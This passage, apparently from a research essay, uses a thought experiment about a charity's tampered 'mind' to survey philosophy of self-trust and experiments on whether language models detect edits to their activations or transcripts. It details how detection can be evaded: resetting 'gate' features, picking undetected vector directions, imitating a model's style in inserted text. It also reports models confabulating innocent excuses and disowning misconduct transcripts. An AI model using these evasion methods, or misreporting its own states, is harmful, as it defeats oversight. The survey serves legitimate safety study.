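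A mind can rely on its memory of what it thought before the damage only if it has good reason to trust that memory. Christensen imagines a scientist who decides on Sunday that a certain experimental result would strongly support her theory. On Monday she gets that result, but also learns that someone has put a drug in her coffee that impairs judgments about what explains what. She could still rely on Sunday's judgment if she remembered it perfectly and had good reason to be certain of that memory, so Christensen adds that the drug also distorts memories of one's earlier opinions. Then a vivid memory of Sunday's judgment doesn't help her, even if the drug has had no effect on her. A colleague who saw the same result but did not take the drug can accept the theory, because the doubt is about the scientist and not the experiment.

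A mind can't easily doubt everything, because if it learned that all its reasoning was faulty, it would have to use that reasoning to work out what followed. Some philosophers conclude that nobody can have good evidence for such total doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is hard to reconcile with doubt coming in degrees, since it is unclear when a growing doubt would stop making sense. The charity's mind usually has a smaller problem, because most intruders want something in particular and leave much of the mind alone.

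### Whether approval of a value is evidence for it

Suppose the charity's mind finds that its rule requires only one trustee to approve a payment, and decides that this is a good rule because one approval is faster and the trustees are honest. But the mind is judging the rule by its present values, which an attacker may also have edited to make it care more about speed and less about caution.

Suppose that 98% of untampered minds approve of their own payment rule on reflection, and that 98% of thoroughly edited minds approve of theirs. Approval is then no evidence either way, so a mind that was 50% sure of tampering should still be 50% sure after approving. If a tampered mind's whole state matches that of an untampered mind, nothing it checks can be evidence either way. But an attacker who changes the payment rule can make approval uninformative with a smaller edit, by also changing the standards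 by which the mind judges the rule. The diary can remain accurate and the reasoning sound.

Endorsement is central to Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which distinguishes an addict who wishes not to act on his craving from one who is glad to have it. The unwilling addict's craving moves him against his own will, while the willing addict has made his craving his own. A mind might likewise notice a crude edit that left it acting on a desire it did not want to have. But an attacker could prevent that conflict by also editing the mind's desires about its desires.

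In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele imagines Ann, a philosopher who works extremely hard because she has come to value her work above almost everything else. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares about many other things. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he has brainwashers secretly replace her values with values like Ann's. Beth then reflects on her new life and approves of it as sincerely as Ann approves of hers. Mele argues that Ann governs herself and Beth does not, because they acquired their values differently. Asking them whether they endorse their values would not reveal this difference.

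One reply is that approval is some evidence against tampering if it comes from values that the attacker left alone. The one-trustee rule might conflict with the mind's concern for its donors, its dislike of hurried decisions, and its rule that two people must open the safe. Suppose that because of such conflicts only 70% of edited minds approve of their payment rule, while the figure for untampered minds is still 98%. If the probability of tampering starts at 50%, approval lowers it to about 42% and disapproval raises it to about 94%. So a mind's disapproval of one of its values is much stronger evidence of tampering than its approval is evidence against it.

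Comparing values has the same weaknesses as comparing memories. For example, a conflict between two values doesn't show which one was tampered with. The mind might resolve the conflict between its payment rule and its safe rule by deciding that opening the safe no longer requires two people, which would extend the attacker's edit.

Another reply is to ask where the value came from. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman proposed that a desire is a person's own if they did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted had they attended to it, provided they can reflect on that process without self-deception. Beth would presumably have resisted the brainwashers. The charity's mind can likewise ask whether its earlier self, which refused forty payments with only one approval, would have accepted the change. If it came to accept one trustee's approval after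 a year of discussions about delays, it should be able to find considerations that its earlier self would have recognised as relevant, which an edit does not provide.

The appeal to history explains why Beth's values differ from Ann's, but a mind can test a value this way only as reliably as it remembers acquiring it. An attacker who can write to the diary can invent a year of discussions.

An unchosen cause does not by itself discredit a value, either. Many people would have had a different religion if they had grown up elsewhere, and some philosophers think that learning this gives them a reason to doubt their beliefs. If it always did, people would have reason to doubt most of their values. An attacker's edit is more suspicious than an upbringing because the attacker wanted the money and would have installed the one-trustee rule whether or not it was good. The mind's attraction to the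 rule is therefore no evidence that the rule is good. It could still be good, but the mind would need some other reason to think so, such as evidence that charities with one approver lose no more money than charities with two.

Setting values aside has limits too. Elga argues that someone who set aside all their moral beliefs would have nothing left to judge the reliability of those beliefs by, and so no grounds for doubting them. A person can doubt only part of their morality at a time, and the rest can support or undermine that part. An attacker who edits everything would leave the mind with no unedited part to check the others against.

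Much therefore depends on what counts as a reason for doubt. If a mind had to give up every value it could not independently support, it would lose nearly all of them, even if no one had tampered with it. Katia Vavova and Christensen avoid this by requiring a person to revise a belief only when they have good independent reason to think it mistaken. For the charity's mind, a record of an unknown person writing to the values file would be such a reason, but the mere thought that someone might have done so would not. If the intruder erased that record, however, the mind could follow this rule perfectly and still trust the edited value.

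## Experiments: language models asked to notice edits to their internal states

Someone who tampers with a mind and erases every record of doing so has still changed the mind, and the mind might notice that change directly. Researchers can test this on language models by editing a model's internal state while it runs, leaving the text it reads unchanged, and asking whether it noticed. Some models sometimes detect the edit. But researchers have also found parts of the model that control its answer to this question, and an attacker could edit those too.

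### How to inject a concept

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers and passes the list through dozens of layers that each change it slightly. These numbers are the model's activations. They differ from text to text, unlike the model's weights, which are set during training and stay fixed while the model runs.

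Concept injection changes the activations and leaves the weights and the text alone. To make a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. The result, v, is a concept vector, a list of numbers that represents roughly what is special about bread. At a chosen layer, the experimenter then replaces the activations h with:

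h′ = h + α·v

α is the strength of the injection. If α is too small, the injection has no visible effect, and if it is too large, the model talks only about bread and eventually produces garbled text.

For the charity's mind, this would be like an intruder who leaves the diary unchanged but makes the idea of urgency more active whenever the mind reads an invoice, so there would be no forged record to find.

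### Lindsey's injected-thought experiment

Lindsey told each model that he could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half the trials. He asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection began just before this question and continued while the model answered. He used vectors for 50 randomly chosen words, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers.

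An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, said a concept had been injected, and named the right one. It also had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, because a model can infer an injection from its own answer. In one trial with "amphitheaters", the model first denied any injection, then used the word where it made no sense. Only then did it say it had detected something, which any reader of the transcript could also have concluded.

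Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when concepts were injected at the best strength, about two thirds of the way through the model. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". In some failures, the injection affected the model even though the model didn't report it. When "ocean" was injected, for example, it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

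Lindsey proposes four criteria for calling such a report introspective:

1. Accuracy: the model describes its internal state correctly.
2. Grounding: if the state had been different, the description would have been different too.
3. Internality: the state affects the description without going through the model's own earlier words.
4. Metacognitive representation: the model registers that it has a certain thought, and does not merely have an impulse to say the word.

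Injection tests grounding well because the experimenter chooses the state. The rule about answer order tests internality. Lindsey has only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion. Detecting an injection, unlike naming the injected concept, takes more than an impulse to say the word.

He also tested some simpler explanations. A model might report an injection only because doing so lets it talk about the injected concept, such as bread, so he changed the prompt to let it talk about any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials. Random vectors worked much less well than concept vectors. The model reported them in only 9 of 100 trials, even when they were as large as a very strong concept vector.

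Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best of the nine released Claude models that Lindsey tested, but among the others, more capable models were not reliably better. He ran these tests before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the later studies described here used open models, whose activations anyone can edit. The 20% rate therefore comes from 2025 models and can't be assumed to hold for today's most capable systems.

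### Editing the part that answers

Macar and colleagues studied how Gemma3-27B arrives at its answer. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62 and traced the effects on the model's features, which are patterns of activity that each tend to respond to one kind of thing.

The model's default answer is "no". In its later layers, features that Macar and colleagues call gates push toward that answer, and they are most active when nothing has been injected. In the layers just after the injection, hundreds of thousands of weaker features, which Macar and colleagues call evidence carriers, respond to different kinds of disturbances. One responds to geological terms and becomes active when the injected concept is "granite", while others respond to interjections and changes of subject. Each evidence carrier suppresses the gates slightly, and if enough of them do, the push toward "no" disappears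 and the model can answer "yes".

Macar and colleagues then took trials with an injection and reset the strongest gates to the values they would have had without it. The detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

The injected concept was still in the model after Macar and colleagues reset the gates. When they made the model begin its answer by saying that it had detected a thought, it named the right concept in 46.2% of trials, compared with 57.7% before the reset. They also did the opposite, copying gate values from trials with an injection into trials without one. The model then reported an injection that had not happened in up to 25.1% of trials.

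The checker in Gemma3-27B is therefore part of the state it checks. Someone who can write a concept into layer 37 can reset the gates a few layers later with the same kind of access. This is the same attack as changing the charity's nightly routine to return "not tampered", but the rest of the model keeps working normally.

If the probability of tampering starts at 50% and the checker has no false positives, a "no" from the checker should lower that probability to about 38% when the gates are working, but only to about 47% when the attacker has reset them. An attacker could also make the opposite edit to set off a false alarm, for example to make the mind distrust a genuine record.

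Resetting the gates did not eliminate detection, so other parts of the model must contribute. An attacker would also have to find the gates. Macar and colleagues found them with transcoders, which are trained separately to approximate parts of a model and exist for few models.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, found something similar in three smaller models without using transcoders. They gave each model a prompt with ten labeled tokens and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to answer with a label or "none", and only its first token counted, so nobody had to grade a written answer. On average, the models named the right position in 44% to 66% of trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. They also named a position in 11% to 37% of trials without an injection.

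In each model, the answer depended on two small groups of attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. Resetting the first group, 32 heads that acted as a gate, suppressed reports of an injection even when later heads still carried its location. One or two of these later heads, which Zou and colleagues call routers, largely determined which position the model named. When the gate heads received values from an injection at one position and the routers received values from an injection at another, the models named the routers' position in about 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%.

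An attacker could therefore also let the alarm go off and change what it points to. The charity's mind would then know that something was wrong but might throw out the wrong record.

The two studies place the gates in different parts of the model. Macar and colleagues found that no single attention head mattered much in Gemma3-27B, and traced detection mainly to other components. Zou and colleagues selected their heads as a group, for a different task and in models less than half the size. An attacker may therefore have to search each model separately.

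Edits can also improve a model's ability to detect tampering. Macar and colleagues removed the pattern of activity that makes a model refuse certain requests, a behavior it learns in training. With weaker injections than before, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. The higher detection rate is not worth the false positives if tampering is rare. At a prior of 1 in 1,000, a report of tampering from the altered model would have only about a 0.9% chance of being correct. The researchers got better results by training a single vector that is always present in the model. It raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts the vector was not trained on, with no false positives.

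### Where the detector comes from

Macar and colleagues also traced when the ability appears during training, using OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage. After the stage that trains it to imitate example answers, the model often reported an injection whether or not there had been one. It began to distinguish trials with an injection from those without only after direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same request and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other.

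To find out what mattered about DPO, they retrained the earlier copy in different ways on 5,000 such pairs. A useful measure here is the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, which is zero for a model that can't tell the trials apart:

| Training | Detection rate minus false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Standard DPO | +14.4 points |
| DPO with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 points |
| Imitating the preferred answers only | −13.5 points |
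| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 points |

The comparison between better and worse answers was therefore essential, but leaving out answers on any one subject made little difference. Macar and colleagues don't know why this kind of training produces a detector for edits. Nobody designed the detector, so a developer might weaken it without noticing. Anyone who controls the training could also try to weaken it on purpose.

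### Signals that do not reach the answer

In Lindsey's experiment, the injection continues while the model answers. *Latent Introspection*, by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, describes a test closer to memory tampering. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed a prewritten opening exchange, then stopped the injection and asked the model about it. The only traces left were in the activations the model had stored for that exchange.

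When the researchers simply asked the model whether it detected an injected thought, it gave "yes" a probability of 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. They then added to the prompt a document that explained how a model can use its earlier activations and summarized Lindsey's findings. The probability rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. Irrelevant text of the same length helped much less with this question.

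Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also estimated the model's answer before its last layer by applying its final step, which turns activations into words, to earlier layers. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three. Someone who can read those layers may therefore find clear evidence of an edit even when the model answers "no."

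The informative document did not help every model. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy was 75.2% without the document and 37.9% with it, where guessing would give 50%. The Qwen model reached 68% to 84% accuracy without any explanation of how injection works when it was asked a vaguer question about whether any concept seemed especially salient. One possible reason is that models learn in training to deny having internal states, and a question about injected thoughts triggers the denial. That would fit the large improvement Macar and colleagues saw after removing refusals, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not test this explanation.

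The researchers also told the Qwen model, falsely, that they had retrained its weights. Its accuracy was about the same as when they correctly described the injection. The model apparently couldn't tell which kind of change they had made.

A state may affect what a model does without ever appearing in its reports. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a state representing pain. The state changed the model's behavior, and the researchers could read it from the activations where the answer forms and train the model to name it without error. Without that training, however, their ways of asking produced no more reports than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

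### A bias toward "yes"

An injection might simply make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Victor Godet found signs of this in Mistral-22B, where injections affected the answer to "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" about as much as the answer to the question about injected thoughts. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) attributes the whole effect in the small models it covers to this bias. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), Hahami and colleagues also found that a general shift toward "yes" explained their models' success on yes-or-no questions.

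A general bias toward answering "yes" doesn't seem to explain Lindsey's results. He injected the same concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and it did not say "yes" more often. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, however, found that injections hardly changed the answers to easy factual questions but changed the answers to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. In several of their setups, answers to the confusing questions changed more than answers to the question about injections. An injection may therefore push a model toward "yes" when it is already unsure.

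In another test, Macar and colleagues injected the difference between two concept vectors, then its exact opposite. If detection depended on pushing the activations in one particular "yes" direction, the model should detect at most one of the two injections. Among 1,000 pairs of well-detected concepts, it detected both in 23.3%.

The best way to rule out a bias toward "yes" is to ask a question that "yes" does not answer. Hahami and colleagues asked models which of ten sentences had received the injection, and the models were right up to 88% of the time. When asked which of two injections was stronger, they were right 83% of the time. But locating an edit is easier for a model that already knows there is one. Zou and colleagues also let their models answer "none", and the models sometimes named a position when there had been no injection.

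### Other ways to get the right answer

Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett raised a different concern, which they call causal bypassing, where an edit causes an accurate report without involving the state the report is supposed to describe. This is a strong objection to treating a model's correct naming of an injected concept as introspection, since a "bread" vector makes the model likely to say "bread" anyway. The objection is weaker against detection, because nothing about bread suggests that someone has injected a thought. Macar and colleagues write that Morris and Plunkett consider detection the best existing test against bypassing.

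Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that correctly detecting an edit is not enough to show introspection. A simple rule could report an edit whenever the activations exceeded a certain size, and it would often be right without representing anything about the model's own thoughts. This distinction matters less for tampering, because a mind could use such a rule anyway, but an attacker could evade it by keeping the edit small.

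A model might also notice an injection by comparing it with the text. If "bread" is active, the model assigns more probability to text about bread, so an ordinary question about an experiment looks improbable and the model infers that something is wrong. Macar and colleagues call this probability matching, and report that Lederman and Mahowald found evidence that it explains some, but not all, of the detection in open models. It is still an inside check, like comparing two memories, but it should fail if the injected concept fits the text. For example, extra urgency would look normal to a mind reading an invoice marked "urgent".

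Singh and colleagues tested whether models can tell an edit to their activations from a strange input. They added a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had both passed a version of Lindsey's test, with few false positives on ordinary trials, but both often reported an injection in the new trials too. When the models could also report a manipulated prompt, Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

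Zou and colleagues reply that noticing an anomaly in one's own activations can still be introspection, if the report depends on the anomaly in the right way. Whichever side is right, the result is a problem for the charity's mind. If an oddly worded email triggers the same report as an intruder's edit, ordinary trials underestimate the false-positive rate. Including strange but genuine inputs among the controls would give a more realistic rate. Singh and colleagues think training could probably teach models to tell such inputs from edits.

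Using random vectors as a control has a similar weakness. Experimenters usually make them the same size as the concept vectors, but *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that vectors of equal size may disrupt the model by different amounts. If a concept vector disrupts the model more than a random one, the model may be responding to the disruption.

### Training a model to notice

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models to report when a concept had been injected into their internal states. The training covered 500 concepts and included trials with no injection, random noise and misleading prompts. On 121 new concepts, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named the concept in 71.2%.

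None of the models gave a false positive in the main test's 125 clean trials, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2.4%. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa moved the injection to different tokens in another test, Gemma 2 9B gave false positives in 4% to 6% of clean trials.

The trained models had learned to detect a particular family of edits. Fonseca Rivera and Africa made new vectors with ten other statistical methods and scaled them to the same size. They compared the directions with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Here are some of the results for Gemma 2 9B:

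| Method used to make the vector | Similarity to the training vectors | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 1.00 | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| Independent component analysis | 0.29 | 3% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

Suppose the charity's mind starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that it was tampered with, and trusts the 95.5% detection rate. If it has no false positives, failing to detect tampering lowers its estimate to about 4%. But if the attacker used a kind of vector that the mind detects only 1% of the time, the estimate should still be almost 50%.

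Such a vector is useful to an attacker only if it also changes what the model does. The detection test did not measure this, but work by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggests it is possible. Their vectors were also made from principal components, and they caused the model to talk about cats.

Training the models to detect injections also made them more likely to give the answers the injections favored. Fonseca Rivera and Africa asked 150 factual questions while injecting vectors that favored a wrong answer. In the five models they tested, the training raised the share of answers that followed the injection by 4 to 25 percentage points. For Gemma 2 9B, it rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. This is partly because strong injections often made the original models produce nonsense, which did not count as following the injection, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the favored answer.

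Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that the signal behind the report does not feed back into the computation that chooses the answer. The training also raised Qwen 2.5 32B's compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23%, even without an injection, and lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 82.8% to 13.0%. Reducing the effect of the training by a tenth raised the mathematics score to 33.2% without lowering detection.

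Without special training, a model can sometimes recover from an injection into its activations. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) found that in 3.8% of the answers a model gave under such an injection, it explicitly corrected itself partway through.

### An attacker who tries to hide

The published rates describe conspicuous edits, since none of these experimenters tried to make their edits hard to notice. Lindsey, like Macar and colleagues, took the main results from the layers and strengths that worked best. Zou and colleagues tested only concepts that their models had already located well in earlier trials.

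A careful attacker would choose concepts that the model usually misses. Gemma3-27B detected "trees" in 97% of trials and "monuments" in none, apparently because "monuments" does not suppress the gates enough. If none of the missed concepts changed the decision as the attacker wanted, the attacker could use another concept and also reset the gates.

However, stronger edits may be harder to hide. After its training, Gemma 2 9B detected almost no injections at half the strength of an ordinary concept vector but more than 90% at double strength. The injections that produced wrong answers were at least four times the ordinary strength. If an attacker has to use a direction the model has learned to recognize, an edit strong enough to get the £5,000 paid may be too strong to hide. The attacker's best chance is to find a direction the model has not learned, and the defender can't train against every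 direction in a space with thousands of dimensions.

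## Experiments: language models shown altered records of their own words

Editing a model's activations requires access to the computers that run it. Altering the record of what it has said is often much easier, because that record is ordinary text.

A language model writes one token at a time, reading the text so far to produce each one. The transcript therefore works as the model's memory of the conversation. The model also carries information forward in stored activations, but it computes those from the same text. If someone changes the text, the model continues from the changed version. Labels mark which turns are the model's own, but whoever assembles the transcript also supplies the labels.

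Suppose the charity's mind runs on such a model and receives the false £5,000 invoice. An attacker can put words in its mouth in three places:

- **Its reasoning.** Many models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The attacker adds a half-finished thought that leans toward paying.
- **Its current answer.** The attacker writes the opening words, such as "I have approved this payment because", and the mind finishes the sentence.
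- **An earlier turn.** The attacker adds a complete message in which the mind agreed yesterday to pay.

### A test using matters of taste

Wang and colleagues tested all three with the questions of taste mentioned earlier. They avoided harmful text in their main experiment because a model might reject a passage about taking over the world without detecting that someone else wrote it. They asked each question in seven different wordings and kept only those that a model answered the same way every time, which left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5. They then inserted text in favor of the option the model did not prefer, let the model continue, and asked it whether all its earlier words were its own. The model had to answer without reasoning first.

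Claude Opus 4.5 detected 34% of the insertions in its reasoning, 35% of those in its current answer and 9% of those in an earlier turn. It never disowned text it had written. If there was one unaltered control for each of the 652 questions, its actual false-positive rate could still be about 0.5%. At that rate, if the prior probability of tampering were 1 in 1,000, a report of tampering would have only about a 7% chance of being correct.

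Results varied widely among the eight models tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 89% of the insertions in its reasoning, though on a different set of questions. Four others, including Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek V3, detected almost none, in their reasoning or elsewhere.

Opus 4.5's accuracy also depended on how it was questioned. With the most effective prompting, it detected 95% of altered reasoning. When it could reason first or had a description of how people insert such text, its balanced accuracy on earlier turns (the average of its scores on altered and unaltered cases) rose from near 50% to about 70%. A quick "no" is therefore weaker evidence that nothing was altered than a "no" after reflection. A vaguer question that did not mention tampering made the model less accurate in every condition.

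As noted earlier, detection and resistance often came apart. The direction of the difference depended on where the text was. The published rates for Opus 4.5 imply roughly this breakdown:

| Place of the insertion | Detected and resisted | Detected but followed | Resisted without detecting | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 23% | 11% | 25% | 41% |
| Current answer | 7% | 28% | 12% | 53% |
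| Earlier turn | 5% | 4% | 28% | 63% |

When the inserted text began the model's current answer, the model often recognized that the words were not its own but completed the thought anyway. If it returned to its own preference after a false earlier turn, it usually did so without questioning whether that turn was genuine.

Detection also depends mainly on the style of the inserted text, while resistance depends mainly on its content. When another model reworded an insertion but kept its argument, the odds that Opus 4.5 would detect it rose nearly fivefold, while resistance hardly changed. When an insertion argued against the model's preference instead of for it, the odds of resistance were about 32 times higher, but the odds of detection were only 1.7 times higher.

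Wang and colleagues saw the same split in a follow-up test on ethical questions and statements about topics such as seeking power. Opus 4.5 resisted 87% of the insertions in its reasoning, compared with 49% on matters of taste, but its detection accuracy fell almost to chance. When it objected, it blamed a leading question or its own "overthinking". A mind that cares about the two-trustee rule might likewise refuse to make the £5,000 payment and apologize for considering it. The money would be safe, but the mind would have no reason to warn anyone that an attacker could write in its transcript.

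An attacker can also exploit the model's reliance on style. Detection fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0% when the model that wrote the insertions first saw five of Opus 4.5's real answers to imitate. If the charity's mind starts with a 50% probability of tampering, a "no" from a check with a 35% detection rate and no false positives lowers it to about 39%. Against the imitator, a "no" about the current answer leaves the probability at 50%.

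Less sensitive models can miss even absurd changes of style. Opus 4.5 flagged 93% of insertions rewritten in pirate dialect, but DeepSeek V3 flagged essentially none of about 2,000.

### Clues left by the experiment

Some of the high detection rates may depend on clues that a real attacker would not leave. Companies such as Anthropic don't let outsiders write into a model's hidden reasoning, so Wang and colleagues put a visible block of "thinking" in the answer instead. When Opus 4.5 explained why it had flagged altered reasoning, it cited unusual structure 97% of the time, almost always the visible thinking tag. An attacker with access to the real hidden reasoning would not need that tag, so the 95% detection rate may not apply to such an attack.

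The researchers found another clue by accident when they gave models long transcripts of programming work and conversation and asked them whether they had written the AI's side. The testing software had added formatting tags to messages by GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. The tags did not appear in the ordinary transcript view, but Opus 4.5 could read them and sometimes cited them as evidence that the words were not its own. Removing the tags shifted Opus 4.5's answers by 24 percentage points on chat transcripts and by 8.5 points in the opposite direction on programming tasks.

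Some models also seemed to judge authorship by success. Gemini 2.5 Pro read a programming session in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had fixed a bug, and claimed the work as its own, saying, "I remember the whole thinking process." Claude Opus 4.6 made the opposite mistake, disowning nearly all programming transcripts, including most of its own successful ones. It would have looked excellent if the researchers had scored it only on other models' transcripts. A more detailed question raised Opus's balanced accuracy on these tasks from 54% to 86%, so part of the problem was how the researchers asked.

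The same difficulty affects another test, in which the transcripts showed an AI system misbehaving, for example by sabotaging research. Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of these transcripts. But a model that denied all bad behavior would also score well, and the researchers could not measure how often Opus 4.5 would disown its own misconduct because they had no real examples of it.

### Edits to a model's reasoning

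Researchers can directly edit the real chains of thought of open models. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four such models on difficult questions in science, mathematics and other subjects. They altered half of the chains and warned the models that this might have happened. The models' accuracy at detecting changes was usually only a little above the 50% expected from guessing, and often the difference was not statistically significant. On two of the three sets of questions, most results were no better than chance even when the second half of the reasoning was missing. In early trials without a warning, the models performed at chance.

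Napa and colleagues also told models that one step had changed, and how, and asked them to find it. On a set of general academic questions, the models rarely found a paraphrased step or the place of a deleted one, with success rates in the low single digits. They located an irrelevant inserted step 42.5% to 89.5% of the time. But when the inserted step was relevant to the problem and just didn't follow from the previous one, accuracy at detecting that anything had changed fell well below 50%. An attacker can therefore avoid the one kind of edit these models find easily by keeping inserted steps relevant.

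The models were also about as good at detecting changes to another model's reasoning as to their own. They seem to have been responding to bad reasoning in general rather than to reasoning unlike theirs. If so, a mind may not suspect a forged argument that is better than its usual reasoning.

Informal experiments in 2025 had already found that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B rarely flagged edits to their reasoning, but noticed more often when an edit contradicted their instructions or affected a decision. In one experiment, the experimenters prompted DeepSeek-R1 to give harmful medical advice, then inserted a thought about putting patients' safety first into its reasoning. The model called the thought foreign in 38% of cases, with a false-positive rate of 2%. Its final advice was still harmful 92% of the time.

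Those experiments also revealed a source of false alarms. With an ordinary prompt, DeepSeek-R1 wrongly reported tampering in 0.1% of unaltered cases. When the prompt gave it a reason to answer incorrectly on purpose, that figure rose to 20%, often because the model became confused about which wrong answer to choose. The charity's mind could make the same mistake if one trustee told it to pay quickly and another told it to wait, because its reasoning would then contain a real conflict that no attacker had caused.

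### What models mention without a question

All these tests ask the model about tampering, but an attacker won't prompt the mind to check. Wang and colleagues therefore compared what models detect when asked with what they mention unprompted. They gave 14 models the same 198 conversations, each with and without a replaced turn. When asked how likely it was that a turn was foreign, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, scoring a replaced turn higher than an original one about 80% of the time. But when asked only to continue the conversation, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies.

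In one conversation, a passage about a piece of software replaced the model's reply to a person upset by a Holocaust denier. Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability that someone had inserted the passage at 100% when asked about that turn. But when it was only asked to continue, it returned to the earlier subject and didn't mention the passage.

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested 19 open models by altering their answers to 100 factual questions as they wrote. Whenever a model wrote "the", a program replaced it with another word, such as "scarf", and the model had to continue from there. The replacements were 100 ordinary words and the phrase "Mandela effect", a name for false memories that many people share, which made 10,100 trials for each model.

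Cetoli measured how the replacement affected the surprise of the model's next tokens. A token's surprise is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it just before writing it. For each model, he compared the average surprise of the eight tokens after a replacement with the average in an unaltered answer to the same question. Surprise was higher after the replacement in all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54. A rise of 0.54 means the model typically gave its own next tokens about 42% less probability than usual.

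Yet fewer than 0.1% of replies said that a word had been substituted. Depending on the model, between 1% and 46% remarked that a word was out of place, and most replies became repetitive or incoherent. The models most disturbed by the replacements were not the ones most likely to comment on them:

| Model | Rise in surprise | Replies that remarked on an odd word |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.54 | 13% |
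| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.40 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.18 | 46% |

When models did comment, they usually made up an innocent explanation. Gemma 3 27B wrote that it had used "scarf" to be playful. Qwen2.5-14B attributed "doormat" to a typing error in the user's question, which did not contain the word. Qwen2.5-72B apologized for writing "rowboat" and explained what it had meant to say, much as people sometimes defend choices that experimenters have secretly switched.

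These explanations are wrong but not absurd, because typing errors and jokes cause odd words in ordinary text much more often than tampering does. A model with no reason to suspect an attacker may be right to start with the innocent explanation. But the charity's mind could explain away each odd entry in its diary and never consider the entries together as possible evidence of tampering.

The experiment also made a correct report unusually hard to write, because the program kept replacing "the" even in the model's explanations. One attempt became "Lantern is replaced with lantern". Other language models judged the replies. The models under test were small enough to run on one graphics processor, so the results may not apply to the most capable systems.

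The rise in surprise shows that the replacement left a measurable trace in the model's predictions, which a better checker might use. It does not show that the model recognized tampering, because an odd word would probably make the next few words harder to predict no matter who wrote it.

### Recognition that does not reach the report

*From Simulation to Enaction* presents evidence of a trace that depends more specifically on who wrote the text. Five open chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then read all the answers. The researchers measured the entropy of its predictions, which is low when the model is nearly certain what comes next and high when many words seem possible:

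H = −Σ over possible next tokens v of p(v) · ln p(v)

Each of the five models had lower entropy, meaning it was more certain, when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's, so the effect can't simply be due to one model writing more predictable prose. The difference was largest in the biggest models and almost absent in the smallest. A version of Llama-3.1-70B that hadn't been trained as an assistant did not show it.

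Part of the explanation seems to be that a model usually assigns high probability to its own words. The researchers found a pattern of activity in Llama-3.1-70B that tracks how unexpected the latest token was. Shifting this activity toward the pattern for unexpected tokens made the model's next predictions less certain, and shifting it toward the pattern for expected tokens made them more certain.

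A mind could in principle check its records by measuring its uncertainty, or entropy, as it rereads them. Unusually high uncertainty about a diary entry might mean that someone else wrote it. But entropy is also low for famous passages that a model has memorized, and a genuine record of a strange day might raise it. The experiment compared averages and did not establish a threshold for individual records, so it gives no detection or false-positive rate for such a check.

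When the researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B directly whether someone else had begun its answer, it used different information. They gave it a request such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and started its answer with "Haggis is". The model reported that the opening wasn't its own, apparently by comparing it with a stored trace of what it had planned to talk about. As described earlier, overwriting that trace could reverse this judgment. Across five subject areas, the probability that the model would answer "prefilled" was between 56% and 99% before the trace was overwritten. Afterward, it was 16% in one area and below 1% in the other four.

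The overwrite worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the verdict, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it needs to report. The researchers also split the overwrite into two components, one along the patterns for surprise and entropy and one containing everything else. The first left the verdict unchanged, and the second reversed it just as the full overwrite did.

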